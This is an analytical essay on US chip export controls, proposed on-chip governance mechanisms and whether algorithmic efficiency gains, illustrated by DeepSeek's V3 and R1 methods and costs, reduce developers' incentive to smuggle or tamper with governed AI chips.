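# Whether algorithmic efficiency substitutes for ungoverned AI compute

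## Governed chips, the ways around them, and the efficiency argument

AI chips are processors that perform the arithmetic for modern artificial intelligence very fast and in parallel. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Engineers and policy researchers have also proposed building restrictions into the chips themselves, so that a chip would reveal its approximate location or stop working when its licence expired.

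Both policies face the objection that a developer short of chips need not smuggle them or break their locks, because it can find better methods and get more out of the chips it already has. This objection drew wide attention when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released strong models in December 2024 and January 2025 and reported training them with a fraction of the usual computing power. If the objection is right, controlling the hardware achieves less than governments hope. But it combines several claims, and separating them requires a few definitions.

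### Compute and efficiency

Compute means the operations used to train or run an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises this threshold for staying fixed while the field changes.

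During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal settings using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, which *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) describes as what happens when a user submits a prompt. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service gives a great many answers, and the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024 do better the longer they compute before replying. A shortage of chips can therefore hurt at either stage.

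Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets from a fixed amount of compute. Suppose a developer can spend C = 10^24 FLOP on a training run, and its researchers find a method that gets from each operation what the old method got from four. The efficiency multiplier, written h, is then 4. Effective compute, hC, is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which means that the new model comes out about as capable as the old method would have made it with four times the compute. The developer has not acquired a single chip. (Writing the gain as one number assumes that it is the same for small and large budgets, which need not be true.)

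Gains of this kind are routine. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, estimates that the compute needed for the same performance halved roughly every eight months over twelve years. That is eighteen halvings, or a reduction by a factor of about 262,000. Over a single year, the same trend gives an h of about 2.8, so a developer whose stock of chips never grew would still see its effective compute nearly triple each year, provided it kept up with the field's methods.

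### What the export controls restrict

The case for controlling chips starts with how people might misuse AI models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of new biological weapons. Chips are the convenient place to intervene because a government can hardly stop an algorithm at a border, whereas compute is, in Ansari's terms, detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable because anyone can count operations. Control is also easier because very few companies, notably TSMC of Taiwan, can manufacture advanced chips.

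In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed broad restrictions on exports to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then sold China the H800, which it had designed to comply with the new rules. According to RAND, the H800 matched the performance of the restricted H100. BIS closed this loophole a year later. In the same revision, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), it extended licensing requirements to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that is especially important for inference. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing tiers for the whole world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it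 would not enforce the rule.

Since then Washington has alternately loosened and tightened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to approved Chinese customers under an arrangement that pays the United States 25 percent, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The following month BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) promised case-by-case review of applications for the H200 and similar chips. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies also need licences (Quartz, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November also covers data centres anywhere that provide such companies with large amounts of compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are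 not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the recent record "inconsistent and mercurial", while the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear but uneven long-run expansion of controls. Both descriptions can be true, so a Chinese developer planning two years ahead has to allow for broader controls and for unpredictable changes along the way.

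### Restrictions inside the chip

Once a chip has left the exporter, neither the seller nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to know who holds it. According to CNAS, the present controls restrict whole countries because the department cannot tell a harmless user from a dangerous one after the sale. One proposed remedy is a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is any secure component in an AI chip or the equipment around it that limits what the chip can do or reports on its use.

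CNAS describes three examples. In location verification, servers at known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check reveals nothing about the chip's work. Bandwidth bottlenecking allows fast communication only within a limited group of chips, which stops a buyer from linking thousands into a cluster to train a frontier model. With offline licensing, the chip uses up a licence as it computes and slows down or stops when the licence is spent.

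Most mechanisms for governing chips are still proposals. Ansari sorts 20 of them by readiness and finds that the stronger ones, such as tamper-proof metering of operations and built-in off-switches, still need research and development. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could build adequately secure versions in 18 months to four years. Ansari, drawing on the same line of work, adds about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Many current chips have security features that could serve as a base, but their makers did not design those features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

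Location checks are the furthest along. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing that they have not been diverted. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", alongside software and hardware, so the act could become law without putting anything new into a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology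 Review. In early December 2026 the act was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but its prospects had improved because the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip measures, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### The ways around, and how strong a lock must be

Governed compute, then, means AI chips whose sale, location or use a law or a built-in mechanism restricts, and which their users operate within those restrictions. Ungoverned compute means chips that an actor can use free of them. There are five main routes to it:

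- Smuggling brings restricted chips to buyers whom the controls are meant to exclude.
- Renting gives a developer the use of chips in another country, beyond the regulator's reach, without owning them.
- Tampering defeats the mechanism in a governed chip.
- Stockpiling leaves a developer with chips that it bought before a control took effect, or that manufacturers made before mechanisms existed.
- Domestic production replaces foreign chips with home-made ones, an effort on which China spent $48 billion in subsidies in 2024 alone, by Hampton's account.

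The last two routes would matter even if every new Western chip had a perfect lock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of one proposed family of mechanisms, lists old stockpiles and secret manufacture among the threats to an international agreement. Below, evasion means any way of getting ungoverned compute that defeats a restriction. Efficiency research doesn't count as evasion because it breaks no rule and adds no chips.

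Nobody working on the problem demands that a governed chip be unbreakable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines "tamper-resistant" measures as those that raise the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. CNAS observes that a protective enclosure can deter tampering if opening it is expensive enough or likely to destroy the chip. Ansari, who comes closest to a numerical standard, says that breaking the chip should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with the rules, and that tampering by states should at least leave evidence an inspector could find.

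Compliance is an odd benchmark, though, for an actor whom the rules forbid to have the chip at all. Such an actor compares breaking the chip with its other options. This suggests that breaking a governed chip need only be less attractive than the attacker's best other way to the same end, taking into account money, delay, legal risk and the chance of failure.

Some invented figures show how the benchmark works. A developer wants the results that 10,000 more chips would bring. Smuggling them would cost $300 million, renting abroad $200 million, and breaking the locks on governed chips $250 million. The developer rents, so a better lock would change nothing. If the regulator shuts off rental, breaking the locks becomes the cheapest option, and the designers have to raise its cost above $300 million. Closing one route therefore raises the standard that the locks must meet. Now suppose that a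 research team could get the same results from the developer's existing chips for $100 million. Because that is cheaper than breaking the locks, they are already strong enough, and they remain so even if the regulator ends both smuggling and rental.

Whether efficiency research belongs on that list of alternatives, at anything near that price, depends on what "the same end" means.

### The argument in four premises

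Put in order, the argument that it does belong there runs as follows.

1. Scarcity makes developers do efficiency research instead of evading the restrictions.
2. That research pays off without much compute.
3. Its gains serve the ends that extra chips would serve.
4. The gains either improve the developer's relative position or carry it over an absolute threshold.

Therefore efficiency limits what an attacker would pay to break a chip.

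The first premise is about behaviour and can be tested against the record of Chinese developers. The second is technical. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use chips, and if the useful experiments are large, the developer with the fewest chips is badly placed to find better methods. The third concerns the different uses of chips. Developers need them for training, for experiments and for serving customers, and a method that reduces the compute needed for one use may not help with another. It may even increase the compute needed elsewhere, since Hampton points out that many algorithmic improvements save compute in training by using more of it at inference.

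Under the fourth premise, a developer can succeed by improving its relative position or by reaching an absolute threshold. Relative position is how far one developer is behind another, measured as a ratio of effective compute, a difference in capability or a lag in months. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability that matters whatever anyone else can do, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon. Suppose the earlier developer, with 10^24 FLOP and a method with h = 4, has a rival with 10^25 FLOP. Before the discovery, the rival is ahead by a factor of 10. If the developer keeps the method private, the factor drops to 2.5. If the rival learns the method too, its effective compute rises to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the factor is 10 again, so the research hasn't improved the developer's relative position. But if a dangerous capability requires 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective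 compute, the developer's 4 × 10^24 FLOP is enough whether or not the rival learns the method.

The right measure of success depends on what the controls are for. A government that wants to stay ahead of China can tolerate a lot of shared progress, but one that wants to keep a particular capability out of certain hands cannot. CNAS points out that as chips and algorithms improve, that capability requires fewer and less powerful chips each year, so the controls have to cover more and more chips to remain as effective.

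The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) states the efficiency argument directly: "Scarcity fosters innovation." It argues that engineers who cannot get large numbers of the best chips find efficiencies that their well-supplied American counterparts have less reason to look for, so the controls may be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow.

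Lin and Heim at RAND reply that scarcity also limits how many experiments a developer can run and how far it can scale up what it finds. They add that American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use the same discoveries to train even stronger models.

Neither commentary is about defeating locks on chips, and even if the controls backfire, it doesn't follow that nobody will pay much to defeat a lock. Brookings mentions remote access to computers abroad and a robust black market in controlled chips as further weaknesses of the controls, and presents both as going on alongside the efficiency research. A developer that does this research and still buys smuggled chips shows only that scarcity encourages research, which is the easier half of the first premise to establish. The argument about locks depends on the other half, that developers do the research instead of getting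 around the controls.

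## What it would mean for efficiency to replace chips

The efficiency argument depends on better methods serving the purposes for which a developer wants more chips. In one sense they clearly do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, points out that a better method lets a developer either reach the old level of capability with less compute or reach a higher level with the compute it has. With h = 4, 10,000 chips do what 40,000 did before. It then seems to follow that the developer has no use for the other 30,000 and so won't smuggle them.

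Neither step is valid, because the word "substitute" runs together three claims:

- Efficiency can reach the same result with fewer chips.
- Efficiency lowers the demand for further chips, meaning what a developer would give for the next one.
- Efficiency removes the motive to evade the restrictions.

By the definition of h, fewer chips can reach the same result, but how many chips a developer uses depends on what it wants. A developer that only wants to reproduce last year's model could do so with a quarter of the chips and sell the rest. A developer that wants the best model it can get will run the new method on every chip it owns. Each additional chip will then add four times as much effective compute as before, which may make smuggled chips more attractive to this developer.

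Lower demand does not by itself remove the motive to evade, which also depends on what evasion costs. Suppose the next chip is worth $60,000 to a developer, and getting one illegally costs $40,000, including the price, the delay and the legal risk. If better methods reduce the chip's worth to $50,000, demand has fallen but the developer still gains by smuggling. A modest fall deters only developers for whom smuggling was barely worthwhile.

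### When a better method makes the next chip worth less

Whether demand for chips falls at all depends on how the developer values effective compute. Let V(x) be the value it places on having x units, where x = hC and C is its stock of chips. V'(x) is the value of one more unit, and V''(x) is the rate at which that value changes as x grows. One more chip adds h units, so it is worth hV'(hC).

A rise in h pulls this figure in two directions. The extra chip does more work, which raises its worth. But the developer's existing chips do more work too, and if returns diminish, each further unit of effective compute matters less. Differentiating with respect to h shows which effect wins:

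d/dh [hV'(hC)] = V'(x) + xV''(x) = V'(x) × (1 − R), where R = −xV''(x)/V'(x)

Since V'(x) is positive, a better method lowers the chip's worth only if the curvature, R, is above 1. R is the percentage by which the worth of one more unit drops when the developer's total grows by 1 percent. Diminishing returns are not enough, because with R = 0.5 returns diminish but a better method still makes each chip more valuable. The same test applies to buying a whole batch of chips, provided that R stays on one side of 1 over the range in question.

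The simplest case is a company that sells answers at a fixed price and has more customers than it can serve. Its value is proportional to x, so V'' is zero and R is zero. A method with h = 4 quadruples the worth of its next chip, which makes efficiency and chips complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. OpenAI seems to see its position this way. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports engineering work that cut the cost of serving one model by 20 percent, and experiments that made its text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. It also states that meeting demand takes both more compute and more productive compute. A company raising money for data centres has reason to write this, but the same conclusion follows from the arithmetic for a seller that has more customers than it can serve.

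If each doubling of effective compute adds the same value, then V(x) = k ln x. The next chip is worth h × k/(hC) = k/C, because the multiplier h cancels out. A developer with 10,000 chips that values a doubling at $100 million would pay $100 million for 10,000 more both before and after the discovery. In this case, R equals 1 and efficiency is neutral.

The logarithmic case matters because Epoch AI's stylised diagrams of progress have roughly this shape, with each multiplication of compute adding an equal step of capability. But equal steps need not have equal value. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many companies' models. Each additional point on an index of model intelligence was associated with a 3.9 percent higher price, so equal steps up the index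 added increasing dollar amounts to the price. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, and if prices track value, then value grows as a power of x, x^b. This gives R = 1 − b, which is below 1, and efficiency becomes a complement again. The evidence for this is thin, because prices reflect costs as well as value, and the index alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices.

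Suppose instead that a developer cares about training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute, A × x^(−α). If value is proportional to the fall in loss, R is 1 + α. Because R is above 1, efficiency lowers the value of the next chip, but only by a factor of h^(−α), and α is small. A fourfold gain in efficiency lowers the chip's value by 7 percent with an assumed α of 0.05, and by 19 percent with an α of 0.15. At the lower exponent, h would have to reach about a million to halve the chip's value, which would take over thirteen years at Lin and Heim's pace of one doubling every eight months. A smuggler's costs are surely more uncertain than 7 percent, so an effect this small would seldom change anyone's decision.

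### A developer with a fixed goal

None of these curves fits a developer that wants only one particular capability. Its V is flat below the threshold for that capability, jumps at the threshold, and is flat again above it, so one extra chip is nearly always worth nothing. It is more useful to compare the outcomes with and without evasion.

Take a developer that has 20,000 chips, could get 20,000 more by evasion, and needs the effect of 100,000 chips under the old method.

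| h | Effect of its own chips | Effect with the evaded chips | What evasion achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 40,000 | Nothing, since both totals fall short |
| 2.5 | 50,000 | 100,000 | The goal, which is otherwise out of reach |
| 5 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Nothing, since its own chips are enough |

At h = 1, this developer has no reason to risk a smuggling operation. Its reason is strongest when a discovery raises h to 2.5, and disappears only at h = 5. In general, if the goal needs the effect of T chips, the developer owns C and evasion would bring D more, then evasion determines whether the developer reaches the goal when h is at least T/(C + D) but below T/C. A developer that can smuggle more chips enters this range at a lower h. If this one could get 80,000 extra chips, evasion would be worthwhile at h = 1. However many chips it could smuggle, the range would still end at h =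 T/C, where its own chips are enough.

The threshold is thus the only one of the four cases in which efficiency can remove the motive to evade altogether, but a moderate gain can also create that motive where none existed. Because methods keep improving, the evaded chips only let the developer reach its goal sooner, by the time h takes to double from 2.5 to 5, or eight months at Lin and Heim's pace. The motive remains absent only while the goal stays fixed. A developer that builds its model and then wants to run it for millions of users is in the same position as the company with a queue of customers.

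### Cheaper use and total demand

The value curves above are assumptions. For chips that serve customers, though, market data provide some evidence of the curvature, because customers' responses to price changes show how much they value additional use.

When a more efficient method makes something cheaper to use, people use more of it, which offsets part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, the extra use exceeds the saving and total consumption rises. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the amount needed for each task (Rogelberg 2026).

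Demirer and colleagues set out the condition in terms of the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 percent. If each unit of use takes 1/h as many chips and competition passes the whole efficiency gain on to customers, the price also falls to 1/h of its old level. With a constant elasticity e, use then grows by a factor of h^e, so the number of chips needed changes by a factor of h^(e−1). When h = 4, an elasticity of 1.5 doubles the number of chips, and an elasticity of 0.5 halves it. This is the curvature test in another form. If the price measures the value of the next unit of use, R is 1/e, so efficiency lowers the demand for chips when the elasticity is below 1.

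Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity by comparing providers on OpenRouter that offer the same open model at different prices. Using about 32,500 daily observations, they found elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on the controls. These figures overstate the response of the whole market because they include customers who only switched to a cheaper provider. So although the figures are borderline for a Jevons paradox, the researchers conclude that the paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run.

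The long run may differ, because companies take time to work out what to do with a cheaper model. Over two years, the price of performance at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 while use grew enormously. Counting tokens, the pieces of text in which companies meter the use of their models, also misses one kind of rebound. Through 2025, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, although any given level of capability became much cheaper, because customers were moving to better models. Where those models need more compute per token, part of the saving goes into quality.

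Not every customer moves up to the most capable model. In the same data, people who wanted translation used models that averaged 0.32 on the intelligence index, and programmers used models that averaged 0.51, when the best available model scored above 0.7. It seems that weaker models are good enough for translation, so a more efficient method there mostly reduces the number of chips needed.

Prices changed much more in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter halved the price of two of OpenAI's models, Luna and Terra, in late July, and OpenAI then cut its own list prices, leaving Luna 90 percent cheaper and Terra 60 percent cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, compared with 1.1-fold for a sister model whose price did not change. Simple division gives elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra, so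 total spending on both models rose.

But roughly three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. A customer who switches from one company's model to another's adds far less to the demand for chips than the increase in the new model's use. The later change in use is even harder to explain by price alone. When OpenRouter's discount ended in mid-August, the price of both models doubled, but their combined daily use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the discount.

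Something other than price was evidently driving demand, and figures from Vercel, whose gateway connects applications to AI models, also suggest this. In May, customers paid almost 20 percent more per token than in April and used 20 percent more tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July the price per token fell by 13.6 percent and spending grew by 37 percent, which implies that customers used about 59 percent more tokens. Use thus grew whether the price rose or fell. One likely cause is the spread of agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026) reports that agents began to use more tokens than people did on OpenRouter around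 1 February.

Some buyers did save money. The price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to data from Ramp, a platform that tracks corporate spending (Fortune, 2026). The heaviest 1 percent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. The share of use going to the most advanced models was also falling, so these businesses were moving to cheaper models, the reverse of the 2025 pattern.

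The evidence favours a short-run elasticity somewhat below 1 for the whole market. Efficiency gains alone would then free some of the chips that serve customers, but not for long in a market where use can grow by half in a month for other reasons. A developer deciding whether to smuggle chips cares about its total need for them, whatever the cause.

### Liang Wenfeng on his customers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks that his customers respond to price even less than this. He told investors so at a closed meeting in May 2026. The account comes from 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper that checked the transcript with an institution invested in the company. (Bloomberg's reporters are more careful: Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, call the comments "widely attributed" to him.)

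Liang explained that DeepSeek sets its prices so that the equipment pays for itself in ten months. At that level, doubling the price would barely change how many tokens people use, and cutting it would add little demand because everyone can already afford the service. Taken at face value, this puts the price elasticity of demand near zero. A method that doubled inference efficiency would then nearly halve the number of chips DeepSeek needs to serve the same customers, which would be a very strong case of substitution.

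DeepSeek's own conduct only partly fits the remark. In the month of the meeting, it made permanent a 75 percent discount on its leading model, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, which would make little sense if low prices attracted no customers. In the same month, its share of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent, while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent. Its models were also new, so price can't explain the whole increase. Still, Liang's remark may hold for DeepSeek's existing customers but not for those it could win from rivals.

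In August, DeepSeek raised its prices. The cheaper of its two main models went from $0.28 per million output tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The company wanted customers to move their work to quieter hours. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) reports that a version of that model released at the end of July had become the fastest-growing ever by token use. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* describes demand for computing outpacing supply.

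DeepSeek's peak-hour charge doesn't refute Liang's remark about price. Customers who hardly notice the price may still need ten times as many tokens once they start running agents, and the charge can spread their work over the day without reducing it. But it fits poorly with Liang's other claim to the investors, that demand rather than compute would ultimately limit sales to businesses, because within three months DeepSeek was using prices to ration scarce capacity.

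DeepSeek would have had another use for the chips even if demand for its service had not grown. Liang told the same meeting that a lack of compute had stopped the company from scaling up, and that it chose the size of its models based on the resources it had. He added that lower costs let it train larger models. Training one as large as the biggest in existence, he said, would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting chips for research.

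Suppose a company uses 6,000 chips to serve customers and 4,000 to train models. Demand for its service is fixed, and a new method doubles the efficiency of inference. Serving customers now takes 3,000 chips, so the company moves the other 3,000 to training, where they are as useful as 3,000 smuggled chips would have been. If the value of training compute is logarithmic, the value of one more chip falls by 43 percent as the number of chips in training rises from 4,000 to 7,000. A gain in inference efficiency can therefore weaken demand for more chips even where the same gain in training efficiency would have left it unchanged. But the company can free at most the 6,000 chips that were serving customers. If it plans to train on 50,000 chips, it would still be 40,000 short even if it could serve every customer without using any chips.

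## What DeepSeek's releases showed about efficiency

DeepSeek's reputation for needing few chips rests on three models. It released V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December, followed in January 2025 by R1, a reasoning model it made by training V3 further. The company published its methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can work out where the savings came from. Most of the methods would help developers whichever chip they use, and V2 already used the two most important ones.

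### Less arithmetic and less memory

A language model is a stack of layers, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture of experts divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most layers of V3 have 256 experts. A router scores them for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores, and a ninth expert always runs. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. V2 used 21 billion of its 236 billion.

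*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta had released five months before V3. A mixture of experts also has drawbacks. The chips must hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and they must constantly send tokens to one another because the experts sit on different chips. Routers also tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. To balance the load, DeepSeek slightly lowered the routing scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raised those of underloaded ones.

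The other large saving is in memory. A model writes one token at a time and stores data about every earlier token, called the key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text at each step. With long texts, the chip can spend more time fetching this cache than computing. Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads, which relate a token to the earlier text in parallel. An ordinary design would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention compresses these into 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild what each head needs, and stores another 64 for the token's position. The total is 576, about 57 times fewer.

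V3's key-value cache takes 70 kilobytes per token across its 61 layers, at two bytes per number. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes, even though its attention heads already share keys and values. The smaller cache matters most at inference, where it lets each chip serve more users at once.

V3 added 8-bit training, which in theory doubles the speed of arithmetic compared with the usual 16 bits and also saves memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one very large number can cause the numbers scaled with it to round to nearly zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, which limits an outlier's effect to its own group. The chips also kept running totals to only about 14 bits, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2 percent, so DeepSeek moved the totals into 32-bit storage at short intervals. When it compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, the losses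 stayed within 0.25 percent of each other.

### Working around the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's export-compliant H800s, whose weak point was the speed at which they could exchange data with each other. The eight chips in each server, or node, are linked by a fast connection called NVLink, which Nvidia had slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Zhao and colleagues. Slower InfiniBand links connect the nodes.

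Slow links are a serious problem for a mixture of experts. In V3's training, communication between nodes took about as long as computation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, avoids nearly all of this delay by overlapping one piece of work's computation with another's communication. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four nodes, which reduced traffic over the slower links. It avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single multiplications across several chips and depends on fast NVLink. The workaround still required 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication instead of arithmetic.

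Only the last of these measures is clearly an answer to the H800's constraints, though Zhao and colleagues present them all that way. The four-node rule deals with the gap between fast links inside a node and slower links between nodes. That gap is about four to one on the H800. It would be wider on an unrestricted H100 with the same network cards, because the H100's NVLink is more than twice as fast, so the rule might well help there too.

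| Method | What it saves | Does it answer a limit of the H800? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | No, and it adds traffic between chips |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory at inference | No |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory per operation | No, though the 32-bit totals fix a flaw in that whole generation of Nvidia chips |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Partly, since any cluster with heavy traffic gains |
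| Four-node limit | Traffic between nodes | Partly |
| No tensor parallelism | Traffic within a node | Yes |

### A cheaper way to train reasoning

R1 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. The usual method runs a second model alongside the first to predict how well each attempt will go, and this second model is often about as large as the one in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method that does without it, group relative policy optimization. The model answers each question 16 times, and DeepSeek scores every answer against the average of its group:

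advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek could check answers with simple rules or test programs, so it needed no human graders. R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained without worked examples of reasoning, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

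The new method saves compute rather than making the model more capable. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the older method came close to the same results after careful tuning. The new method also does not depend on the H800.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. At $2 per chip per hour, two runs on 512 H800s, lasting about 198 and 80 hours, account for nearly all of it.

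### What $5.6 million paid for

A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. V3's initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text it could handle took 119,000, and the final training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to estimate a cost of $5.576 million.

The GPU-hours reported for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training compute to V3, predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and concluded that V3 follows the earlier scaling laws. This shows that the reported hours fit the model's stated size and amount of training text, but it can't show where that text came from.

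The dollar figure covers much less than many headlines suggested. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it is only a rental price multiplied by a number of hours, it also excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster, R1's training and the chips that serve customers.

Some of the missing research can be estimated from the technical report, which describes six test runs on models about the size of V2: two on 540 billion tokens, two on 578 billion and two on roughly a trillion. If they used as many GPU-hours per operation as the main run, they would have taken about 470,000 GPU-hours, or a sixth of the official total. This estimate covers only the larger experiments that DeepSeek published.

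In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei relayed a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation in total, worth around $1 billion. If the number is right, V3's entire training took the equivalent of 56 hours of work by all those chips.

Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. In DeepSeek's tests of the two base models, V3 scored 61.6 to Llama's 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems and 65.2 to Llama's 54.9 on a set of programming tasks.

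Meta's model took 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3 and 9.8 times as many operations per token. If Meta trained on a similar amount of text, nearly all of V3's advantage came from doing less arithmetic, and very little from doing it faster on each chip. So the mixture of experts was the main source of the saving. The 8-bit training and scheduling seem mostly to have brought DeepSeek's chips, which have slow links, up to about the speed Meta got from the H100.

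### How much was ahead of trend

DeepSeek's elevenfold saving over Llama in five months is far ahead of any usual rate of progress, partly because Meta had built a dense model when mixtures of experts were already years old. The saving therefore reflects Meta's caution as much as DeepSeek's inventiveness, and is a poor measure of the trend.

Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American rival Anthropic, compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been trained nine to twelve months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". He described V3 as coming close to American models seven to ten months older. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so by January 2025 an equally good model should have cost a quarter to a third as much as Sonnet. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet and allowed another factor of two for that. By this estimate,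 it would have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much, and he called it "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

His result depends on two guesses. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, Claude cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3. His eightfold figure also includes a full year of progress, although V3 came only seven to ten months after Claude. The table shows the expected cost ratio for that shorter gap under various assumptions.

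| Assumed fall in cost per year | Expected saving if V3 is weaker by a factor of two | Expected saving if V3 is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 4.5- to 6.3-fold | 2.2- to 3.2-fold |
| 2.8-fold (Lin and Heim) | 3.7- to 4.8-fold | 1.8- to 2.4-fold |

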